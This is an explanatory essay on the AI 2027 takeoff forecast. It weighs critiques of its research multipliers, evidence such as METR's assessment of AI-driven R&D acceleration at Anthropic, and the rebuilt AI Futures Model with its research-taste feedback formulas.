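Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* makes the most specific challenge to the SC's multiplier. The reviewer expects very good coding agents soon, but thinks an SC would make research only 1.2 to 3 times as fast, because companies are short of chips for experiments. The reviewer also asks why companies haven't already hired people to catch bugs and watch overnight runs, if that would save so much compute. Part of the answer is that an SC would be much cheaper than people, but the question is a fair test of the larger gains AI 2027 lists.

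The reviewer also compares two companies with 1,000 researchers each. One has 6 million chips and 33,300 automated coders, and the other has 5 million chips and 200,000 coders. The reviewer would bet on the first, which suggests that AI 2027's company uses too much of its compute for coding.

This objection has little effect on the takeoff if it applies only to the superhuman coder (SC). With the other inputs at their medians, a starting multiplier of 3 adds about two months to the takeoff, and a multiplier of 1.2 adds about eight. The reviewer expects the later multipliers to be much smaller too, which would matter more, but gives no figures for them. The range of 1.2 to 3 is also a guess.

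Newman worries more generally about forecasts that add up the steps in a complicated process. In Second Thoughts, he argues that surprises are more likely to slow such a process than to speed it up. Kokotajlo pointed out to him that this is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take even after doing similar ones. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a member of the AI 2027 team wanted to think more about how much the timelines method resembles planning.

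*Comments on AI 2027* raises a similar problem with the forecast of when the SC will arrive. Forecasters list the skills AI still lacks, but once AI has those skills, they discover that it needs others. One of the forecasters accepted in reply that people had once made this mistake about chess, but thought that earlier tests had been more obviously far from superhuman coding. The takeoff forecast is partly protected from this problem because its case for a missing scientific advance can cover unforeseen obstacles, though only ones that people would overcome within years.

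Experts outside this debate disagree about how likely automation is to dramatically accelerate AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this disagreement at a workshop held in July 2025, where some participants saw the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The report still concludes that a dramatic acceleration is possible enough to justify preparing for it now.

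### Explicit guesses or hidden ones?

The authors don't dispute that their numbers are mostly guesses. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer to the takeoff forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement and is highly uncertain. They called such judgement necessary because "there simply isn’t enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) has almost the same disclaimer, so the wording doesn't imply that the takeoff estimate is the weaker of the two.

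The forecasters argue that anyone with a view about takeoff is guessing, and that a model at least makes the guesses visible. When the AI Futures Project introduced its later model, it argued that readers can see which arguments matter most and replace any number they disagree with. This is a good argument for publishing the forecast. Because Kokotajlo and Lifland showed their working, a reader can find the arithmetic slip in the SAR's multiplier or work out how long the takeoff would last if the speedups were half as large, which would be impossible with an unexplained feeling that takeoff will be slow.

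Making a guess explicit doesn't make it more accurate. The AI Futures Project thinks that forecasts based on quantitative trends have a better record than intuition alone. That supports its forecasts of when coding will be automated, which extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. It gives little support to the takeoff forecast, because there are no past superhuman AI researchers (SARs) or superintelligent AI researchers (SIARs) on which to base a trend.

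By the end of 2025, Lifland thought that his adjusted date of 2030 for the superhuman coder (SC) looked closer to the truth than the 2028 given by his model in the timelines forecast. The newer model's median was several years later than the old one's, mainly because the team had changed how it modelled AI's effect on research, and less because of new evidence about AI.

Kokotajlo considers the later model the best available account of how AI might automate its own research. But he doesn't trust it very much on timelines, and he trusts it even less on takeoff, because takeoff is "a very poorly understood phenomenon" that few people have studied. In December 2025, he expected little new evidence about takeoff over the following year, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better values for the inputs. If he is right, a larger survey could improve AI 2027's multipliers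 without showing whether dividing human-only time by a multiplier is a good way to forecast takeoff.

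## How much has AI sped up coding and AI research so far?

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs speed up its research for more than a year before the takeoff begins, so anyone can compare the story's first multipliers with evidence. The scenario and its milestone table give these figures:

| Date in the story | AI | Progress multiplier | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
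| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 (the superhuman coder, SC) | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | about 26 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 250 | about 126 |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | 2,000 | about 1,000 |

The last column shows how fast AI improves overall if only the software half of progress speeds up, so with a multiplier of 3, AI improves (1 + 3)/2 = 2 times as fast. According to a footnote in the scenario, overall progress is twice as fast in March 2027, slightly less than the 2.5 times in the table.

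Hardly any studies measure the multiplier itself. Most measure something narrower, such as coding speed. The most important recent study measures the growth of test scores, which depends on compute as well as software.

### Five quantities that are easy to confuse

The *share of code written by AI* is the easiest figure to collect but the least informative about speed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. A company could reach 100% and work no faster if its engineers spent as long checking code as they used to spend writing it.

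*Time saved per task* is how much less time a job takes with AI than without it. *Code output* is the number of lines of code or pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a project. *Finished products* are things somebody can use, such as a new version of an app or a completed study. The *progress multiplier* is how much faster AI software improves with AI's help.

AI's share of the code, the speedup in coding, and the speedup in research can differ widely within one team. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks: four on coding, three waiting for experiments, and three on planning and interpreting results. Then AI starts writing 90% of the code and cuts the coding to one week. Code now takes so little effort that the team writes twice as much of it for each project, adding tests and charts it would once have skipped.

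| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | 90% |
| Speed of writing a line of code | 8 times |
| Code written per week | 2.9 times |
| Projects finished per year | 1.4 times |
| Progress multiplier, if the extra projects are as useful as the rest | 1.4 |
| Overall pace of AI progress | 1.2 times |

Even if coding took no time at all, each project would last six weeks and the multiplier would be about 1.7.

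### Studies of programmers

The best-known experiment on time saved is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

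The AI tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI tools in late 2026. The gap between the developers' estimated and measured speeds is still relevant, because several of the newer figures depend on people judging their own speed.

By the time of METR's follow-up study, described in February 2026, developers had grown so used to AI that they didn't want to work without it. One told METR (2026) that doing so felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Developers also kept some tasks out of the study, and if AI would have helped most with those tasks, the study's average speedup is too low.

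The AI Futures Project gives the follow-up's result as a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times and treats 1.04 as roughly a minimum. METR suggested reducing the problem by running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and by relying more on records of how people work in practice.

Such records generally show larger effects, but they measure output. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

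Coding activity rose to as much as 2.8 times its old level and releases rose to 1.3 times, so releases went through only about a quarter as many doublings as coding activity, which is close to the example above. The ratio is rough because 2.8 is the largest effect on coding, and a release may contain more than it used to. But it suggests that most of the additional code doesn't lead to additional products, at least not soon.

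### What does eight times as much code mean for research?

Anthropic's code output has grown much more. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become.

He assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as it was before 2025, and tries several standard economic models of how code combines with a researcher's other work. In every model, coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive.

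A simplified version shows why the answer is above 2. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and every project needs a fixed amount of code. Instant coding would then double the number of projects, and so only double the amount of code. To write eight times as much, researchers must also be using more code per project. If they do that because it helps, their productivity must have more than doubled. Under a common formula that gives code and other work equal weight, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which makes code a poorer substitute for other work, the gain is about 2.7.

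The assumption that the extra code helps is weak. In the LessWrong discussion of Kwa's note, a reader connected this assumption to wasted code, since output could never more than double under fixed proportions. When code costs almost nothing, people will write programs they barely need, and AIs may also write longer code. If Anthropic's extra code were worth as little as the code in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study, an eightfold rise in code would mean only about 1.7 times as much finished work.

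Kwa says the conclusion is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. He also says that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did.

His figure measures the productivity of researchers, who still share a fixed supply of chips. AI 2027 assumes that a tenfold cut in compute leaves people working 40% as fast. On that assumption, doubling staff productivity makes research about 1.5 times as fast, and multiplying it by 2.8 makes research about 1.9 times as fast. The same conversion helps interpret the much larger figures that Anthropic's employees report.

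### Why do staff report a twelvefold gain?

Anthropic regularly asks its staff how much AI helps them. The answers have risen steeply.

| When | Model in use | Reported speedup |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.25 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| A few months before October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 |
| October 2026 | The most capable internal model | about 12 |

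The first two figures are from the AI Futures Project and concern coding. The last two are from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* and cover each person's own work. Of these, the first is a median among particularly heavy users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from an internal survey.

METR treats such answers as weak evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey for its sample size, how its questions were framed and how finely those questions distinguished between answers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called the October answers "very weak" evidence because they were low-effort replies to informal Slack polls, and because a gain for one employee isn't the same as speeding up the whole company.

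Staff may also count work that nobody would otherwise have done. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari* reports that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would not have done without it. Those tasks add to output but are probably worth less than the ones people were already doing.

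Still, a twelvefold gain in personal productivity is partly compatible with a modest acceleration in AI progress. Under AI 2027's assumption about compute, researchers who are 12 times as productive make software research go about 4.5 times as fast. Since only half of AI progress comes from software, overall progress is about 2.7 times as fast. If staff also overrate their productivity by as much as METR's developers did in 2025, the personal gain falls from 12 times to about 8, and overall progress is about 2.3 times as fast.

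### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

The best evidence on Anthropic as a whole comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's researchers examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and records of code and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

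They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if it were actually 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

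METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. This fits its staff interviews, in which employees said that AI mainly helps people do research and contributes little on its own. METR did see some signs that AI's independent contributions will soon matter more.

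METR found no strong sign that a shortage of ideas, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. It isn't confident, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

METR's result can be converted into AI 2027's terms. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. The whole speedup has to come from the software half, so the software multiplier is 2 × 1.8 − 1 = 2.6. The table shows the same conversion for other estimates. METR published the first column, and the other two are calculated from it.

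| Acceleration of overall progress | Part due to AI, if 80% | Implied software multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's ways of analysing the scores) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgement) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 1.4 (with other companies' models included) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 (main estimate from the index) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 (METR's central judgement) | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgement) | 2.6 | 4.2 |

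These are slight underestimates of the multiplier as AI 2027 defines it. METR compares the present with 2024 and 2025, when Anthropic's staff already had some help from AI, whereas AI 2027 compares it with research that uses no post-2024 AI.

### How firm is the twofold figure?

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the index estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores, and drops to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. The drop could mean that part of the acceleration is specific to Anthropic.

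It also rests heavily on models that outsiders can't test. Earlier estimates from Anthropic were lower. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that Anthropic published with the model in September, found no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the Opus card's estimate as at least 1.5 and the later Haiku 5.5 card's as about 1.7. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR added newer, unreleased models. As Zvi points out, someone looking only at public models could still argue that Anthropic made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

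With only a year of data, a few strong models at the end can change the slope considerably. According to Infobae, METR warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. The estimate could also be too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up again.

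Epoch AI examined four measures of AI ability since 2023 and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines fitted those three best, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That shift came from a new way of training models, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is doing the research. METR's comparison period begins before the first reasoning models came out and ends well after, so some of the acceleration it found could be a late effect of that change. METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% is meant to exclude such causes, but readers can't check how METR reached it.

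Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to withhold details "that could accelerate other AI developers". The published evidence therefore supports METR's conclusions less strongly than the full evidence did, and readers have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

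Anthropic's commercial interests don't obviously explain the result, because its public estimates were more cautious than METR's. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as finding that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

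The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats dramatic acceleration as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project cites a separate estimate by Greenblatt that AI made research staff 1.7 times as productive. After the compute conversions used above, that is an overall speedup of about 1.2, which is within the range he expected.

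### Automation measures from the companies

Anthropic also tracks the share of its AI research that Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the models were in effect assessing their own role.

The index measures who leads the work, not how fast it goes. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. If Claude led that 26% at the same speed as a person, the multiplier would be 1. If Claude also helped people with the other 74%, the multiplier could be well above 1.35. The 26% share is therefore compatible with METR's estimate but doesn't support it.

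The index's growth is more striking than its level. Zvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd that has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automating nearly all of it by the end of that year. But a company is likely to start with the tasks that are easiest to hand over, so half a year of growth from almost nothing doesn't show how quickly AI could take over the choice of research directions.

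OpenAI's figures have a similar limitation. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the company's agents completed successfully needed some human intervention.

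OpenAI has reportedly also rated GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, "High" for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, "High" meant that a model's help was comparable to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One way to reach the next level, "Critical", was a sustained fivefold speedup over 2024. A "High" rating therefore indicates what kind of help OpenAI thinks its model can give, but not the size of the speedup.

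METR is finding it difficult to measure capabilities even in public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update on tests of these models, concludes that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### Are the benchmarks misleading?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should pay less attention to benchmarks and more to what AI does at work. He criticizes the use of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for an AI to complete it at a given success rate. Extrapolations of the trend in time horizons imply that AIs will soon complete tasks that take people years.

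Naam compares these extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. In his reading, real research is much messier than a test, and the AIs succeed only at much shorter tasks. The gap is also widening, since between June and October 2026 the length of task that OpenAI's AIs completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either AI 2027 or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

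He blames this on how people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out work with unclear goals or no agreed answer. He thinks METR understands this problem and credits the group with trying to fix it.

This is a serious objection to AI 2027's timetable, in which AIs take over coding in March 2027 and research a few months later. AIs that need help with most half-day tasks in the autumn of 2026 would have to improve very quickly to meet either date.

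This objection is weaker against METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration. An AI that can't be trusted with a week-long project may still finish 20 one-hour tasks a day for a researcher who checks the results, and METR's interviewees mostly described this kind of help. Data on task length also depend on which jobs people choose to give an AI. As a model improves, staff may give it messier work, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of a given length.

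Naam and METR also studied different companies. Naam writes that he uses little evidence from Anthropic because it has not released data as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's published evidence covers only Anthropic.

But his criticism of benchmarks does apply to the index behind METR's figure of 1.9. If scores on well-specified tasks rise twice as fast while ability at messy work rises at its old rate, Anthropic has not doubled the kind of progress that would lead to an SAR. Also, doubling the index points gained per year means doubling progress only if each point represents an equal advance. OpenAI's figures would be most useful here if the company published the same real-work measure over several years, since four months is a short time to judge a trend.

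### Is AI ahead of the story?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, changed its estimate of the speedup from AI within a few months. In August 2026, it judged that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The speedup from AI was further behind the scenario than most other measures, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

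After METR's report, the team reversed that judgement for the speedup. In a post quoted by Zvi, Lifland wrote that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario's footnote puts the doubling of overall progress in March 2027, five months after October 2026.

The conversion used here gives a less dramatic result, with Anthropic roughly on schedule. AI 2027 gives no multiplier for October 2026, but if the multiplier rises smoothly from 1.5 in February 2026 to 3 in January 2027, it reaches about 2.5 in October, almost the same as the 2.6 implied by METR's estimate. METR's range, 1.5 to 4.2 after conversion, is consistent with anything from eight months behind schedule to about five months ahead, so the evidence can't show which of the two readings is right.

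Either result makes AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the SC more believable. The reviewer at Inference Magazine expected an SC to speed up research only 1.2 to 3 times. Anthropic's current AIs still mostly assist people, so they are well short of an SC. If they already give a multiplier of 2.6, an AI that could do all of the coding should give more. This inference is much weaker under the lower estimates. If the acceleration is 1.4, the current multiplier is about 1.6, and the reviewer's range remains possible.

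None of the measurements tests the jump from a 5x speedup to 25x or beyond, because people still choose the research directions at every company that has published data.

The final table compares the story with the evidence. The entries for April, September and October 2026 in the second and third columns assume the smooth rise described above.

| Date | Multiplier in the story | Overall pace in the story | Evidence |
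|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | Developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast per coding task, probably an underestimate (METR's follow-up) |
| April 2026 | about 1.7 | about 1.4 | Coding 4 times as fast, by Anthropic staff's own estimate |
| September 2026 | about 2.3 | about 1.7 | Overall pace at least 1.5, but no sustained doubling (Opus 5.5 system card) |
| October 2026 | about 2.5 | about 1.7 | Overall pace about 2 (1.3 to 3), with about 1.8 due to AI; implied multiplier 2.6 (METR) |
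| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | None yet |

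## What did the authors change when they rebuilt the model?

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts of coding automation and takeoff with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. For each step in the old takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose how long humans alone would take and a multiplier for how much AI would speed up the research. Instead of requiring these inputs, the new model simulates how research improves AI and how better AI speeds up research, and it calculates the multiplier, which the team now calls "uplift". The new model also lets the company's supply of chips grow during the takeoff, which the old forecast did not allow.

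With Lifland's settings, the median takeoff is slower than in AI 2027, mainly because of a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

### Milestones without the thirtyfold advantage

The old milestones, superhuman coder (SC) and superhuman AI researcher (SAR), required AIs to outnumber the human staff 30 to 1 and work 30 times faster. The new milestones drop both requirements. The team now judges each AI by what it could do if it were placed in the present day, so that the standard doesn't change as companies grow.

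| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Compute it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Code as productively by itself as the company's human coders would without AI | 5% of the company's |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Meet the AC standard, and show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of copies of the best researcher | 5% for coding, 1% for research taste |
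| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Lead the best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median, counted in standard deviations | Same as the SAR |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Half of the US's AI compute must be enough for any 10% of those jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do the same jobs at a level twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional | A large technology company's |

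The AC is more capable than it looks because, as Lifland explained on AXRP, an AI that can fully replace a human coder is probably already much better than people at most coding tasks. In the model's median run, coding goes 32 times as fast when the AC arrives. Kokotajlo would put the speedup at 20 times, because a company can also use AIs for coding tasks that they do less efficiently than people. AI 2027 had guessed a speedup of about 100 times for the SC.

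The change to the SAR matters more when comparing forecasts. AI 2027 gave its SAR a multiplier of 25, largely because of the extra speed and numbers. The new SAR only has to make the human researchers unnecessary, so it can arrive earlier and at a lower multiplier. A takeoff that starts from the AC also includes more progress than one that starts from the SC, so the starting point explains part of any difference in length.

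The new model adds a stage, TED-AI, between SIAR and ASI. The team also changed what "median professional" means in the bar for ASI. It now means the level that the median person who took the SATs, the American college entrance tests, would reach after professional training in the job. This keeps the bar from depending on how large or selective a profession is. The link between skill at AI research and skill at everything else is still "very rough", in the team's words, so the new model does little to settle the dispute about the last step.

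### How research improves the AI

The simulation repeats a loop of five relationships:

Experiment throughput = *f*(coding labour, experiment compute)

Research effort = experiment throughput × research taste

Software efficiency ∝ (total research effort so far)^(1/β)

Effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Research taste ∝ (effective compute)^*M*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The function *f* is the kind of production function discussed earlier, in which extra coders soon run short of chips. Taste multiplies the result, so a company that chooses experiments twice as well gets twice as much research effort from the same chips.

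Research effort accumulates into what Lifland calls the research stock. The parameter β describes how hard new ideas are to find. To make software ten times as efficient, the company has to multiply its stock by 10^β. The last relationship creates a feedback loop, because a more capable AI has better taste, which raises research effort again. The parameter *M* sets how much taste improves. Each tenfold gain in effective compute multiplies taste by 10^*M*, until taste nears its upper limit.

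The team split the old returns parameter, *r*, into β and *M*, which lets them look for separate evidence on each. Lifland said on AXRP that the simulation starts in the 2010s and that the team sets β to make the simulated history match the real one. Earlier work had often borrowed the figure from other fields or estimated it crudely.

Coding and research taste affect progress differently as the model run goes on. Fully automating coding greatly speeds up research, but this speedup soon reaches its limit, and further improvements in coding matter less and less.

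How long the step from AC to SAR takes therefore depends on how much full coding automation speeds up research, how good the AC's taste already is, and how quickly taste improves. Kokotajlo checked the AC's level of taste against his intuition. With his default settings, AIs have the taste of a median AI company researcher at about the point where they make coders work ten times as fast, which sounded right to him.

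### Can better taste keep progress accelerating?

The fastest runs depend on what the team calls a "taste-only singularity", in which improvements in taste alone keep progress accelerating. To test for one, the team imagines a company that has fully automated its research, has no new chips and gets no further help from better coding. The team then checks whether each doubling of uplift still takes less time than the last.

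With training compute fixed, effective compute rises only through software. Taste then grows in proportion to the research stock raised to the power *M*/β. To double taste, the company has to multiply its stock by 2^(β/*M*), so each doubling takes 2^(β/*M*) times as much new work as the one before. The company does that work twice as fast, because its taste has just doubled. The length of each doubling relative to the last, *b*, is therefore

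*b* = 2^(β/*M*) / 2 = 2^(β/*M* − 1)

This is below 1 whenever *M* is greater than β. Lifland's median values give

*b* = 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

The company has to multiply its research stock by 2.07 to make software ten times as efficient, and that gain improves its taste by a factor of 1.77. The next tenfold gain takes twice as much work, but the company is less than twice as fast, so progress slows down.

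The ratio *M*/β serves the same purpose as the old *r*. With Lifland's medians, it is about 0.79. The old model's values, 1.56 to 2.77, gave a *b* of about 0.7.

When *b* is below 1, any number of doublings fits into a limited time. If the first takes *t* months, the total is

*t* + *bt* + *b*²*t* + … = *t* / (1 − *b*)

The table applies this to a company whose first doubling takes two months.

| *b* | Six doublings (64-fold) | Twenty doublings (about a million-fold) | Unlimited doublings |
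|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.9 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 0.7 | 5.9 months | 6.7 months | 6.7 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 3.3 years | never |
| 1.2 | 20 months | 31 years | never |

No real company would reach infinite uplift in 6.7 months, because taste has an upper limit. The sum shows only that the doublings before that limit would not take long.

A *b* of 0.7 leads to a singularity and a *b* of 1.2 does not, but the practical difference is smaller than that sounds. Going from a multiplier of 25 to 1,600 requires six doublings, which in this example take six months when *b* is 0.7 and twenty months when it is 1.2. The slowdown becomes severe only if superintelligence requires many more than six doublings.

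In this model, *b* can't go below 0.5. However quickly taste improves, each doubling takes at least as much work as the last, so the twofold rise in speed can at most halve the time it takes. The team lists this as a limitation but notes that runs with *b* near 0.5 are already extremely fast.

### Why the new estimate is less aggressive

The team attributes most of the change in *b* to how quickly AIs improve at research taste. The new model assumes a slightly wider gap between the best and median researchers (3.7 times, up from the 3.25 that AI 2027 used for taste), and the team considers its estimate of β fairly aggressive, so neither of these would slow the takeoff.

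If β is 0.315, the old values of *r* correspond to an *M* of 0.49 to 0.87, so AI 2027 in effect modeled taste as improving two to three and a half times as much with each tenfold gain in software efficiency as the rebuilt model does.

The team estimates *M* by combining the gap between median and best researchers with the speed at which AI crosses it. The estimate of the gap comes mostly from asking people who work at AI companies. To estimate the speed, the team measured how long AI took to pass through the human range in other abilities. This is better evidence than AI 2027 had, though it assumes that research taste will behave like those other abilities.

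The medians are also close to the threshold, since a 27% higher *M* would lower *b* to 1. Assuming AI crosses the human range at the same speed, this would require the best researcher to have 5.3 times the median researcher's taste instead of 3.7 times. Differences of this size are well within the disagreement expected from a small survey, so the median *b* of 1.2 is weak evidence against a taste-only singularity.

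### What the simulations show

The team ran the model many times with different parameters. These are the results with Lifland's settings:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Taste alone makes each doubling faster than the last (*b* below 1) | 38% |
| Taste alone accelerates progress at least as strongly as in AI 2027 (*b* below 0.7) | 17% |
| SC to ASI at least as fast as AI 2027's median | 38% |
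| AC to ASI in under one year | 26% |
| AC to ASI in under three years | 43% |

The two 38% figures match by coincidence. Many more runs match AI 2027's speed than match its *b*, because the test for *b* leaves out new chips and better coding, which the full simulation includes. A company whose doublings would otherwise slow down can keep up the pace for a while by adding compute.

New chips also shorten the slow runs. In most of AI 2027's runs, software either took the company to superintelligence within a year or two or stalled for decades. The new model produces fewer extremely fast or extremely slow takeoffs. In some runs, software progress still stalls, and the company reaches superintelligence only after years of buying more compute.

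Both forecasters think takeoff will be faster than the model predicts. Lifland raised the estimated chance of getting from AC to ASI within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip manufacturing and growth in the wider economy. These effects take longer than software improvements, but he thinks they could matter within a year, so the company might reach ASI within three years even without a taste-only singularity. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer chips.

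Lifland thinks the model's unknown mistakes probably make its takeoffs too fast, but he gives that less weight than the factors that would make them too slow. Kokotajlo largely agreed and also moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He wanted to re-examine work that has to happen in sequence, since the model treats a shortage of experiment compute as the main constraint.

In the AXRP interview, published in August 2026 but recorded some months earlier, Lifland gave a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten. These figures fit his December estimates of roughly 30% within one year, 50% within two, 60% within three and 80% within ten. The median is nearly twice AI 2027's thirteen months, though it is measured from an earlier starting point. His estimates leave about a 20% chance of more than ten years, close to the roughly 25% that AI 2027's inputs imply.

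### Why early automation goes with a fast takeoff

In runs where the SC arrives in 2027, the chance that *b* is lower than AI 2027's rises from 17% to 35%. The team gives two reasons. Some parameters make automation more powerful both before and after the SC, so a run with high values reaches the SC early and then moves quickly through the later milestones. The team also correlated how fast coding and taste improve, because it expects that an AI that learns one quickly will probably learn the other quickly.

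The team built this second link into the model as an assumption, so the simulations are not evidence for it. Kokotajlo isn't sure the overall pattern is right. Part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if coding is automated late, because companies will have built up enormous amounts of compute by then. Whatever method finally works may also be very inefficient at first, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

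Lifland expects growth in compute to slow a lot in the 2030s, which is a reason to expect the opposite. A company that automates coding in 2035 would own more chips than one that does so in 2027, but its stock would grow more slowly during the takeoff. Both factors matter, and the two forecasters seem to emphasise different ones.

### The August 2026 changes

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added the time needed for training runs to its model, which made takeoffs somewhat slower. After seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's test, some of the forecasters also raised their estimates of research taste, which has the opposite effect.

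The table gives each forecaster's median values. The last column is a rough calculation, not a published result. It applies the formula for *b* to these values, with β kept at 0.315, and assumes that Lifland's December *b* of 1.2 came from his earlier values.

| Forecaster | Speed at which AI's taste improves | Best researcher's taste relative to the median | Approximate *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
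| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Brendan Halstead, August 2026 | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

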